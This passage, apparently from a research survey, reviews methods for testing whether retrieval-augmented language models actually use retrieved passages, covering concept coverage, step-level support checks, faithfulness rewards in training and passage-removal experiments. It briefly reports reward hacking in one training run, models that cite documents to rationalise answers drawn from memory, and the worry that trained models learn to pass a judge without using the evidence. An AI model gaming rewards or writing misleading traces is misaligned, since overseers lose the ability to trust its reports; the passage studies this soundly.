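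### The no-retrieval baseline

The model may already know what the passages say, so a researcher should also ask the question without them and calculate the coverage of the same entailing set. Suppose the model then writes that bridges of this kind usually close because their cables corrode. That trace contains the same two concepts, corrosion and cables. Coverage is 0.25 both with and without retrieval, so retrieval added nothing to the score.

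This baseline requires a second run, and preferably several, since a model may write a different trace each time. It is also better to compare which concepts the traces cover than how many, because two traces could each cover two of the eight concepts and have none in common. If the trace written with passages had mentioned the repair bill and the detour, those would have been much stronger signs of uptake, because the model would be unlikely to produce them without the passages.

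With the baseline included, the main patterns have these interpretations:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High entailing coverage, well above the baseline | The trace took up the supporting passages | The model repeated details that made no difference to its answer |
| High entailing coverage, no higher than the baseline | The model already knew the content | The model took the content from the passages but could also have recalled it |
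| Low entailing coverage, high neutral coverage | Passages that were only on topic distracted the model | The answer needed background from them, or the classifier mislabelled them |
| High contradicting coverage | The trace followed the contradicting passages | The trace discussed those passages in order to reject them |
| Many concepts found in no passage | The model relied on parametric memory | The model inferred them from the passages, or the extractor missed a paraphrase |

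The DeR² experiments include a baseline of this kind. Doctoral students wrote each question from a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025. They listed the concepts needed to solve it, then collected some documents that contained those concepts and others that covered the same topic but did not help. The researchers gave models the question alone, the question with documents, or the question with the list of concepts. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Concept recall is the share of the students' list that the model applied in its trace.

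| What the model received | Concept recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.279 | 55.2% |
| Question and relevant documents | 0.280 | 61.7% |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 0.278 | 48.8% |
| Question and list of concepts | 0.686 | 75.0% |

On average, giving the models the relevant documents had almost no effect on how many required concepts appeared in their traces. Without the baseline, a reader might have attributed the 0.280 to the documents. The effect varied between models. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 0.297 to 0.339 with the relevant documents, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 0.236 to 0.212.

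The documents did still raise accuracy by 6.5 points. Deka and Singh's Bio-GRACE score offers a way to put such gains in proportion. It is based on the probability that a model gives to the correct verdict on a claim, and it divides the improvement from retrieved evidence by the improvement from the reference evidence. A rough version of that calculation with the DeR² averages gives 6.5/19.8 for accuracy, so the documents provided about a third of the benefit of the concept list. For concept recall, it gives 0.001/0.407, or less than 1%.

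Paraphrase may explain part of this mismatch. The extractor looked for concepts that were explicitly applied in a trace, and a model can use a theorem without naming it. In the bridge example, a trace might include the phrase "the steel ropes holding it up had rotted away". A person would recognise this as corroded cables, but a program might not, and coverage would then fall from 0.25 to 0. The DeR² models also got more than half of the answers right, although the extractor found less than a third of the required concepts in their traces. Either the models had other ways to solve the problems or the extractor missed many of the concepts they used.

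Recall reached only 0.686 even when the models were given the list of concepts (fourth row of the table), which gives some idea of the measure's practical limit. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* interprets this as a failure to understand unfamiliar concepts. Solutions that didn't need every concept could produce the same result, as could missed paraphrases. Until someone compares the extractor's lists with human ones, it seems unwise to treat a gap of 0.3 as evidence that the model overlooked anything.

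Two features of the experiment also make its baseline harder to interpret. The researchers accepted a question only if a model failed it three times without the concepts, but the 14 models they later tested averaged 55.9% when given only the question, so the questions depended less on the documents than intended. The researchers also shortened texts of more than 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle, so some required concepts may never have reached the models.

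### Separating retrieval failures from reasoning failures

When an answer is wrong, the labels for the gold answer and the coverage can suggest what to repair. If no passage entails the gold answer, the retriever probably failed to find the evidence. If a passage does entail it but the trace contains little of that passage, the model overlooked the evidence. If the trace contains the evidence and the answer is still wrong, the fault probably lies in the reasoning. Making these distinctions requires both the labels and the concepts, which is perhaps the best argument for combining them.

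Each of these failures is common enough to matter. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that read only some of the paragraphs available to it. Of its 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference answer exactly. The system had read every necessary paragraph for 1,510 of those questions and had missed at least one for the other 1,248. Some of the 1,510 were correct answers in different words, so the number of true reasoning failures was lower. This split varied between benchmarks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system had missed a necessary paragraph in 37% of the mismatches on HotpotQA and 8% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

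*DiagChain* (2026) uses a benchmark that asks AI agents to reconstruct cyberattacks from evidence. Smaller models most often failed by finding a piece of evidence and then not using it, while larger models, including GPT-5.5, more often failed when putting the evidence they had found in order. DeR² also points to overlooked evidence. In samples of 50 wrong answers, a language model found a core concept missing from about 39 when models had only the question, and from 34 when they also had the relevant documents.

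The diagnosis can still be wrong when a system searches in several steps. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares two such systems. ExecutionRAG keeps a register of the information it needs and marks each item as resolved. If it marks an item too early, the researchers can see this and count a reasoning error. A-RAG has no register, so when it answers from incomplete evidence, the researchers generally attribute the error to the missing passage, even though the model may have stopped searching too soon.

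Comparing the labels with the concepts in the trace can wrongly attribute a failure to the retriever. This happens when the model ends its search too early, so no passage entails the gold answer. It also happens when two passages support the answer only in combination and the classifier processes them separately.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to separate these failures by combining entailment scores with repeated runs. They split questions into facets, smaller questions that each ask for one fact, and built a grid with a row for each facet and a column for each retrieved passage. Each cell holds the passage's similarity to the facet and a score for how well the passage supports the model's answer to that facet. The support score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction,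 so it runs from −1 to 1.

The models answered every facet in three modes. In "Strict RAG", they could use only the passages and were told to decline if the passages were insufficient. In "Soft RAG", they could combine the passages with their own knowledge, and in "LLM-only" they received no passages. Elchafei and colleagues then sorted the facets into five categories. The percentages are averages for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B.

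| Category | Defining pattern | Medical questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The retriever finds nothing relevant and Strict RAG declines | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | Passages on the topic contradict or fail to support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | Strict RAG fails, but Soft RAG or LLM-only succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | LLM-only fails, but Strict RAG succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
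| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

The researchers conclude that models fail to use good evidence four to seven times as often as retrievers fail to find any. The figures for "helpful" facets are useful because they come with a no-retrieval baseline. The figures for "overridden" facets are much less convincing, as one of the study's examples shows.

The original question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl went on to win the Heisman Trophy, and one of its facets is "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?" Strict RAG declined to answer, while the other two modes correctly answered yes. Elchafei and colleagues classify the facet as overridden because the best passage had a high similarity score of 0.77. But its support score was only 0.103, and they describe the evidence as insufficient. A model that declines here is following its instructions, and the problem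 is that the retriever didn't find adequate evidence. The facet also contains the answer to the original question, which makes it easier for a model to answer from memory.

The results for individual models raise the same doubt. On the medical questions, the share of facets in the "failure" category was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini, even though the facets and the retriever were the same. The choice of model should not affect whether the retriever found relevant passages. The categories seem to reflect how readily each model declines to answer as well as the quality of the evidence. Labelling each passage against the gold answer would have separated passages that supported the answer from those that were only on the topic.

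### Citations, similarity and self-assessment

Some researchers ask which whole pages or documents the trace drew on instead of extracting concepts. *DocTrace* (2026) does this for questions about long documents by comparing the pages a trace refers to with the pages people marked as evidence. Precision was 75.9%, recall was 71.7%, and the average F1 was 72.5. *DocTrace* takes these scores as a sign that the traces use the retrieved evidence effectively, but a trace that referred to every page it received would have scored almost as well, because the retrieved pages had an F1 of 72.2 before any reasoning.

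Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, offer the strongest defence of reading use from a trace. They argue that a trace written with all the documents available already reveals how the model uses its evidence. Their measure, Trace Utility Gain (TUG), has four versions:

- **Citations** give a document credit if the trace cites it, and reduce or withhold the credit if the model says it lacks enough evidence to answer.
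- **Roles** also take into account whether the model labels a document as support, background or irrelevant, and whether it cites the document only to reject it.
- **Similarity** compares numerical representations of the document and the trace.
- **Self-assessment** asks the model afterwards how much it relied on each document.

The researchers combined the document scores for each question and tested how well the combined score predicted a correct answer. The table shows the Spearman correlation, averaged over five datasets. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row is a traditional retrieval score that depends only on how high the first relevant document ranks, not on the trace.

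| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Roles | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Self-assessment | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Similarity | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rank of first relevant document | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Similarity is the closest of these signals to concept coverage, since it measures shared content and can allow for paraphrase. It predicted correct answers hardly any better than the rank of the first relevant document did. Citations predicted them much better, but part of that advantage may come from the rule about insufficient evidence. Declining to answer usually counts as wrong on the benchmark, so a score that falls whenever the model declines will correlate with correctness regardless of citation quality. Saleminezhad and colleagues did not test that rule separately.

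Citations were also an imperfect guide to which documents were useful, judging by the models' own labels. When the prompt asked for roles, the models gave the label "background" or "irrelevant" to 12.4% of the documents they had cited.

A measure can predict correct answers without detecting evidence use. A model that post-rationalises, like the second Berlin model, can answer correctly and get a high citation score even though the document made no difference to its answer. Such cases strengthen the correlation between citation score and correctness. Saleminezhad and colleagues leave measuring each document's causal contribution to future work.

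## The case for testing whether the evidence supports each step

Measuring a document's causal contribution requires running the model more than once. Many researchers instead test whether the passages support each step of the trace, which requires only the text. They consider this test useful in its own right. Someone who has to act on an answer wants to check how the trace gets from the passages to the conclusion, and an unsupported step is a problem for her regardless of how the model produced it.

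*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls this property "context faithfulness". A step has it if every claim it introduces is either supported by the references or a valid deduction from them. This is groundedness applied to single steps. The paper contrasts it with "process faithfulness", which is faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a trace could accurately report the model's reasoning and still contradict the passages.

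Suppose the clinician's RAG system writes that the guideline sets a six-hour interval between doses, that the guideline doubles the interval for patients with kidney disease, that this patient has kidney disease, and that the interval is therefore twelve hours. She can check each step in about a minute. If one fails, she knows what to look up. If she had only a single verdict on the whole answer, she wouldn't know where to start.

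Checking only the answer would also miss many unsupported steps. Pham and colleagues had people label every step in 437 traces from ten models. Among the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

### From passages to a verdict on each step

The simplest procedure is to split the text into statements and use a classifier to check whether the retrieved passages entail each one. *VeriCite* (2025) applies this to a draft answer and discards any statements that fail. *FaithRL* (2026) applies a similar test to segments of a trace. Its judge model may accept a segment only if the evidence strictly supports it, and may not use outside knowledge.

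This works well for steps that report what a passage says, but deductions are harder. The following invented trace draws on two of the earlier passages about the Harlow bridge. Passage 1 says the county closed the bridge in March 2019, and passage 3 says a 2017 inspection recorded corrosion in two cables.

| Step | Each passage alone | Passages and earlier steps | Only supported steps as premises |
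|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The county closed the bridge in March 2019. | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| 2. A 2017 inspection had found corrosion in two cables. | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| 3. The corrosion was therefore on record more than a year before the closure. | Neutral | Entailed by 1 and 2 | Entailed by 1 and 2 |
| 4. The inspectors advised the county in 2017 to close the bridge. | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
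| 5. The county therefore took more than a year to follow their advice. | Neutral | Entailed by 1 and 4 | Neutral |
| **Share of steps supported** | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Step 3 is a sound deduction, but neither passage entails it alone. The checker could join all the passages into one premise, but classifiers tend to do worse on long premises, and the classifier would have to find and compare both dates at once, even though steps 1 and 2 have already picked them out. Steps also refer back to each other. For example, a reader needs step 4 to know whose advice step 5 means.

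If earlier steps count as premises, the invented advice in step 4 makes step 5 look supported. An earlier step should therefore count as a premise only if it is supported too, as in the last column.

The checker then has to combine the verdicts. Averaging them gives a score, such as 0.60, that is convenient for comparing models. A stricter rule fails the whole trace if any step fails. This makes sense when the conclusion depends on every step, but it is harsh when the only unsupported step is an aside.

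*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for following support through a reasoning trace. The algorithm starts from the description of a problem or a medical case, not from retrieved passages, and a language model classifies whether different sets of earlier steps support each later one. These links form a hypergraph, because one link can join several premises to a step.

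The algorithm works backwards from the step it is checking. It needs to find only one set of premises that supports the step, but every premise in that set must lead back to the case description. If it finds such a path, it labels the step "supported". If earlier steps appear to support the step but no path reaches the case description, the label is "unsupported", and if nothing supports it, the label is "orphan". If the passages replaced the case description, step 4 of the bridge trace would be an orphan and step 5 would be unsupported, so a reader would know to look at step 4 first.

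Kohli and colleagues also added a fourth relation, "implied", for inferences to a likely explanation, which would be neutral under the usual three labels. Doctors often reason from findings to a probable cause, so a checker that accepts only strict entailment would reject much of what they write. The system keeps an implied link only when the nearest premise is close to the step in the trace, but entailment has no such limit. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) also separates explicit from implicit support when checking biomedical reasoning.

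### How often the steps lack support

Much of the evidence comes from agentic systems, or search agents. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward typically depends only on the final answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, asked what the resulting traces look like, using three scores:

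- **Think-Search faithfulness** is the share of searches for which the preceding thinking gives a good reason.
- **Information-Think faithfulness** is the share of thinking blocks that draw on the information just retrieved and agree with it.
- **Think-Answer faithfulness** is the share of final answers that the last thinking block supports.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For the third, the researchers checked whether the answer's text appeared in the last thinking block. They had tried an entailment classifier, but it often rejected coherent pairs because the answers were short. These are the results on HotpotQA.

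| Agent | Correct answers | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1-7B, also rewarded for format | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch-7B | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Even the best of these agents failed the Information-Think test about four times in ten. Accuracy would not have revealed the differences between them, since DeSA-7B answered almost as many questions correctly as Search-R1-7B, but its Information-Think score was less than a third as high.

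An agent can score low without having invented anything. Zhou and colleagues read traces from the agent with the format reward and found that it often went from the retrieved documents to its next search without discussing them. It still got as many answers right as the version that discussed them more. The test correctly shows that a reader could not follow this agent's reasoning, but the documents may well have affected its answers.

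GRACE describes the errors in more detail. Two of its four datasets contain questions that require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, and nearly all the errors on these questions involved mishandling evidence. The other two datasets come from reasoning exams, and nearly all the errors on those were bad deductions. Pham and colleagues grouped a large sample of errors by similarity and arrived at four categories of evidence error and four of deduction error. The examples below are invented.

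| Kind | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | Giving a traffic count for the bridge that no passage contains |
| Grounding | Contradiction | Stating that the bridge stayed open throughout 2019 |
| Grounding | Confusion | Attributing the bridge's corrosion to the ferry |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | Claiming that the passages give no reason for the closure |
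| Inference | Reversed reasoning | Reading "corroded bridges close" as "closed bridges are corroded" |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | Mistaking one of an author's premises for the conclusion |
| Inference | Rule violation | Applying a rule to a bridge that the passage exempts |
| Inference | Overreaching claim | Turning "may have weakened the cables" into "weakened the cables" |

The distinction helps determine how to fix the error. A better retriever might supply the missing traffic count, but it would not stop a model from reversing a rule.

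In the Wikipedia datasets, 44% and 49% of steps were unsupported, compared with 29% and 31% in the exam datasets. The researchers chose traces on which three judge models had disagreed, so these rates are not typical.

Groundedness violations were the most common grounding error, at 46.2%. This category includes outside knowledge, so a true statement counts as a failure if it comes from the model's training rather than the retrieved passages. This is defensible because a reader with only the passages can't tell whether such a statement is correct or made up. An exception for common knowledge seems sensible in practice, though researchers would have to decide what that includes.

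Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested support in a clinical setting. They wrote 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and asked each one with three sets of passages from the guidelines, for a total of 99 test cases. The first set contained the right passages, the second mixed them with distractors, and the third contained only misleading passages.

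Their "reasoning fidelity" score, from 0 to 1, represents the probability that the retrieved evidence supports the reasoning. They computed it from entailment and cross-checked it with a language-model judge. The results table reports a closely related "inference score", the judge's confidence that the context supports the reasoning. Of the 18 models, 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly, and their inference scores ranged from 0.773 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.903 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

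Support and accuracy can differ widely. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an inference score of 0.882, but it got 22% of the multiple-choice questions right and none of the yes/no questions. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to get every yes/no question wrong, so the exact-match scoring may have failed to recognise the model's answers.

A model that follows the misleading passages closely should get a high fidelity score but answer incorrectly, while a model that ignores them and remembers the guideline should get a low score but answer correctly. The main results table doesn't separate the three conditions, so it doesn't show how often either happened. The inference score measures whether the context supports a model's reasoning, although Potluri and colleagues interpret it as showing whether the model incorporated the context into that reasoning.

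### How far to trust the checkers

People can apply these tests fairly consistently. Pham and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a step was faithful with a kappa of 0.82. Automatic checkers do less well on the same steps. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 at 78.5. Naming the category of error was harder, and Gemini scored 72.1.

Small models can improve a lot with training. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.6 to 71.2 after training on steps that other language models had labeled. A clear prompt also helps. Gemma 4 31B fell from 77.5 to 68.8 when the prompt left out the list of error categories. All these scores come from steps chosen for their difficulty, so the checkers would probably do better on ordinary traces.

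Kohli and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in open-ended medical reasoning. Two physicians labeled 305 steps that a language model had written about 40 real urology cases. Four models then judged the steps directly and also labeled the links for the hypergraph audit.

| Model | Direct: good steps accepted | Direct: bad steps rejected | Audit: good steps accepted | Audit: bad steps rejected |
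|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 20.7% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.5% | 10.3% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 98.8% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 4.1% | 59.4% | 51.0% |

The direct judges accepted nearly every step, so they are no use to a clinician looking for mistakes. The audit caught far more bad steps. Kohli and colleagues combine the two rates into a balanced F1, on which the audit scored between 0.549 and 0.577 and the direct judges between 0.079 and 0.370.

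But the audit also rejected almost half of the good steps, and flipping a coin would give a balanced F1 of 0.50. With GPT-OSS-120B, the audit accepted good steps 17 percentage points more often than bad ones, compared with 16 points for the direct judge. Most of the audit's improvement with that model seems to come from being stricter, not from being better at telling good steps from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, had a gap of 31 points.

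The comparison is somewhat unfair to the audit, because the physicians judged whether steps were clinically sound, while the audit only checks whether the trace supports them. A sound recommendation based on general medical knowledge would count as an orphan if nothing in the case description led to it. The audit labeled 38–46% of the medical steps as orphans and only 6–10% as unsupported, whereas the two labels were about equally common in mathematics. Retrieved textbooks or guidelines could supply some of the missing premises.

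### When support becomes a training target

If developers can score the support for each step, they can also reward that support during training. Zhou and colleagues did this with Search-R1. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and they added 0.05 for Information-Think faithfulness and, in one version, 0.02 for Think-Answer faithfulness. Calling a large judge model millions of times would have been too expensive, so they trained a smaller judge on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels to assign the Information-Think reward.

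Rewarding both correct answers and Information-Think faithfulness worked best. The average Information-Think score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The Information-Think score rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires linking more facts.

These results come from training that rewarded only correct answers at first and added the support reward later. When Zhou and colleagues used both rewards from the start, Information-Think faithfulness reached 0.766, but correct answers fell back to 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to increase its support reward in ways that made it worse at the task.

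Pham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three sizes of Qwen3. Training the smallest model with a reward for answers alone improved its answers but lowered the share of supported steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised the share to 74.6% and improved the answers slightly more than the answer reward alone. The largest model followed the same pattern with smaller changes, as its share of supported steps fell from 78.3% to 76.1% with the answer reward and rose to 79.1% with both. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make a trace harder to check, even as the model becomes more accurate.

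CRAFT goes further by also controlling the form of the trace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, a different team from the one that rewrote benchmarks with unfamiliar names, trained Qwen2.5 models to write a plan, a list of the documents they would rely on, reasoning with citations, and an answer. A judge model then made four checks:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
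- The reasoning cites only documents on the list.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims.

The judge's reward is the share of checks passed, so a trace that passes three of the four earns 0.75. Separate rewards, which need no judge, cover the format, whether the answer is correct and whether the list contains exactly the documents the question requires. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of traces the judge considered consistent and supported overall.

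| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| All rewards except the judge's | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| All rewards | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

The middle row is the most informative. On MuSiQue, the share of supported traces rose by 25.4 points, and 23.5 of those points came from rewarding correct answers, the right documents and a tidy format, without any reward from the judge.

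Some of the gain probably comes from practice with the template. When the untrained model had to write only reasoning and an answer, 76.5% of its MuSiQue traces passed, compared with 58.5% using the full template. Training with the simpler template raised the pass rate by 6.6 points, to 83.2%. The two templates are not strictly comparable, because the judge has fewer things to check in a simpler trace, but the 25-point gain with the full template overstates how much better the model became at reasoning from documents.

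### Judging the documents before answering

Rewarding supported steps does not directly teach a model what to do when the passages disagree or don't contain an answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to handle both cases. Before answering, the model labels each document as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, and notes its key fact. It then classifies how the documents relate, for example as conflicting opinions or outdated information. Finally, it writes an answer with citations, or refuses if the evidence is insufficient.

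In such a trace for the bridge question, the model would say that passages 1 and 2 support corroded cables and passage 5 supports the lorry, identify the conflict, and then report both explanations or explain why one source is better. This is close to having the model label the passages itself.

Mishra and colleagues trained on 943 examples, including a small validation set, and tested on 736 others. In 128 of the test examples, the documents did not support any answer and the model should have refused. They report four scores, which they call CATS:

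- **Grounded Refusal** measures whether the model refuses when it should and only then.
- **Behaviour Adherence** measures whether the answer suits the type of conflict, such as presenting both sides of a disagreement.
- **Factual Grounding** is the share of claims that a suitable document supports and that the answer cites.
- **Single-Truth Recall** is the share of responses that adopt the correct answer as their own conclusion.

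Training greatly improved refusals. Across three prompts of different lengths, refusal F1 was at most 0.429 for untrained models and at least 0.826 for trained ones. Prompting alone was much less effective. Giving untrained models worked examples of the reasoning produced a refusal F1 of 0.302–0.525, and asking them to write notes on each document produced no correct refusals.

The other scores changed less than the headline result suggests. Single-Truth Recall improved in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about as many as chance would produce. With the shortest prompt, Factual Grounding on questions with an answer rose from at most 0.11 to at least 0.86, but that prompt doesn't explain how to cite. Since a claim without a citation scores zero, an untrained model could write well-supported answers and still score very low. With the longest prompt, which explains the citation format,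 Qwen2.5-32B's Factual Grounding fell slightly after training, from 0.851 to 0.812.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from writing the trace. With the shortest prompt, two models trained on the same examples without traces did worse on every score. But the traces also contain labels for each document and conflict, so the models trained on them received more information. Mishra and colleagues plan to test a version trained on the same labels without the structured trace.

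### Using the evidence or passing the check

An obvious worry about this training is that it rewards what a model writes, whether or not the model used the evidence. A reward for supported steps would teach the second Berlin model to write "Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital" more reliably, and its score would rise while its answer still came from memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, lists a cruder failure in which a system attaches irrelevant evidence to its claims to satisfy a formatting requirement. A good checker would catch that failure but miss the second Berlin model's, because that model's citation is accurate.

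The model might learn to write steps that the checker wrongly marks as supported, or steps that the passages do support but that have no effect on its answer.

The studies provide fairly good evidence that the trained models did not simply learn to exploit the judge. Two people reviewed 500 traces from the trained CRAFT model. The judge had passed 400 of these for having claims supported by the cited documents, and the reviewers rejected only 25 of those 400. If the model had learned to exploit the judge, far more of them should have failed human review. Pham and colleagues scored their trained models with two different judges and both scores rose, although one of the judges had also helped label the training data. The evidence from the search agents is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues scored the trained agents with the same reward model used to train them. That model agreed with human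 labels 91% of the time, but on 100 examples from the original Search-R1.

The second possibility is harder to rule out. Answers improved along with support, which would be surprising if training had changed only the wording, but the improvements were small. Adding a support reward raised answer scores by 1.6 points for the search agents, about 1.75 points on average for CRAFT, and between 0.4 and 3.3 points of F1 in Pham and colleagues' experiment. Even a real improvement in accuracy does not show that the written steps produced it. Liu and colleagues say that their faithfulness score describes the trace, and that they do not claim it recovers the model's underlying computation.

 

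The refusals are probably the best sign that training can affect what a model does with its documents. A model that always answers from memory would still answer when the documents are inadequate, so learning to refuse at the right times suggests that a model's output depends somewhat on what they contain. However, all 128 refusal examples in the test came from the same published resource as refusal examples in the training data, so a model might have learned to recognise the style of that resource. The models trained without traces could have learned the same shortcut but did worse, so it is less likely to explain the whole effect.

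Mishra and colleagues also gave their trained models correct notes on each document, and every measure of grounding and citation improved. So the notes affected the answers. But these notes were supplied as input, so the result doesn't show that the models rely on notes they write themselves. A more direct test of evidence use would be to give a trained model the same question with different passages and see whether its answer changes.

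## The case for changing the evidence and watching the result

A model can produce the same trace from a document or from memory, as with the two Berlin models, so researchers who define evidence use causally want to change the passages and run the model again. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to fact-checking. If a verdict is based on a sentence, the model should stop giving that verdict when the sentence is removed. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) makes a similar case for individual reasoning steps. A method that only observes outputs can't distinguish a step that depends on a premise from one that merely appears alongside it.

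### Ways to change the evidence

Researchers call such a change an intervention, and the simplest one is to remove a passage. If a model answers that the Harlow bridge closed because its cables had corroded, researchers can delete passage 1 and check whether the model still gives that answer. They can also replace the passage with one on the same topic that doesn't support the answer, which keeps the prompt about the same length. Duplicating a passage changes the prompt without changing the information in it. The most precise option is to edit the passage. Changing "corrosion" to "flood damage" in passage 1 leaves everything else in place, and a model that relies on that passage should then give flood damage as the cause.

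Changing the evidence can change the trace or the model's stated confidence even when the answer stays the same, so it is useful to compare all three. If a model gives the same answer with 90% confidence when it has a passage and 50% when it doesn't, it probably used the passage.

A changed answer can also be misleading, because models sometimes respond differently to the same prompt and almost any change to a prompt can affect the output. Running the unchanged prompt again shows how much the answers vary by chance. A placebo condition shows how much they vary after a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as deleting the ferry timetable. If deleting passage 1 changes 40 answers in 100 and deleting the timetable changes 35, passage 1 had little effect of its own.

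### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

Jain and Vedam designed CUE-R to find out what each retrieved passage contributes. They gave a model a question with the top five passages from a keyword search and told it to use only those passages. The model returned an answer, its confidence, a list of the passages it had relied on and a one-sentence reason. They then picked one passage, preferably one that was both on the model's list and marked in the benchmark as supporting the answer, and ran the question again with that passage removed, replaced or duplicated.

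They compared the answers, the groundedness score described earlier and two other measures. Confidence error is the gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is 0.9 confident in a wrong answer has an error of 0.9. Trace divergence measures how much the model's output changed:

*D* = 0.5 × (1 − |*U* ∩ *U*′| / |*U* ∪ *U*′|) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × |*c* − *c*′|

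*U* and *U*′ are the sets of passages the model listed before and after the change, and *c* and *c*′ are its confidence before and after. The table shows results for 200 HotpotQA questions with Qwen3 8B and 100 with GPT-5.2.

| Chosen passage | Qwen3 8B: correct | Confidence error | Divergence | GPT-5.2: correct | Confidence error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.5% | 0.422 | 0 | 69.0% | 0.309 | 0 |
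| Removed | 28.5% | 0.639 | 0.632 | 48.0% | 0.408 | 0.525 |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 0.667 | 0.637 | 49.0% | 0.418 | 0.552 |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 0.424 | 0.074 | 67.0% | 0.338 | 0.077 |

With no passages, Qwen3 8B answered 22% of the questions correctly, so taking away one well-chosen passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval. One question asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. The model gave the right figure with a confidence of 0.9. When Jain and Vedam removed the passage about Brown County, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

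Duplicating a passage was the closest thing to a control in this experiment, and it had little effect on the share of correct answers. So the large drops are unlikely to mean that any change to the prompt makes models less accurate. But Jain and Vedam did not try removing an irrelevant passage, which would have been a better control.

The divergence scores for removal are harder to interpret, because some of the change is automatic. Suppose the model listed passages 1 and 2, and passage 1 is then removed. Even if the model's answer and confidence stay the same, it can list only passage 2, which gives a divergence of 0.5 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.25. The fall in correct answers is therefore better evidence of use than the divergence of 0.632.

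Divergence is more informative when the passage is duplicated, because the model can still cite it. In one case, Qwen3 8B gave the same correct answer after duplication, but its confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Jain and Vedam take such changes as a sign that checking only the answers misses some effects of evidence. But without rerunning the unchanged prompt, it's unclear how much of the 0.074 divergence is ordinary variation.

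### Masking cited and uncited evidence

*DocTrace* includes the kind of placebo that CUE-R lacks. Its task is visual question answering over long documents. The model receives page images, along with the pages' paragraphs, tables and charts as numbered blocks, and writes out its reasoning as a graph that cites particular blocks.

The researchers tested the citations by masking the cited blocks and running the model again. As a placebo, they masked the same number of uncited blocks. Masking cited blocks changed 264 of 319 answers (82.8%), while masking uncited ones changed 30 of 313 (9.6%). The difference of 73 percentage points is strong evidence that the cited blocks affected the answers.

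The test covered only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and the citations behind its wrong answers could be less reliable. The placebo matched the number of blocks but not their length or relevance, so a short heading could stand in for a large table. Masking uncited blocks on the same topic would have been a harder test.

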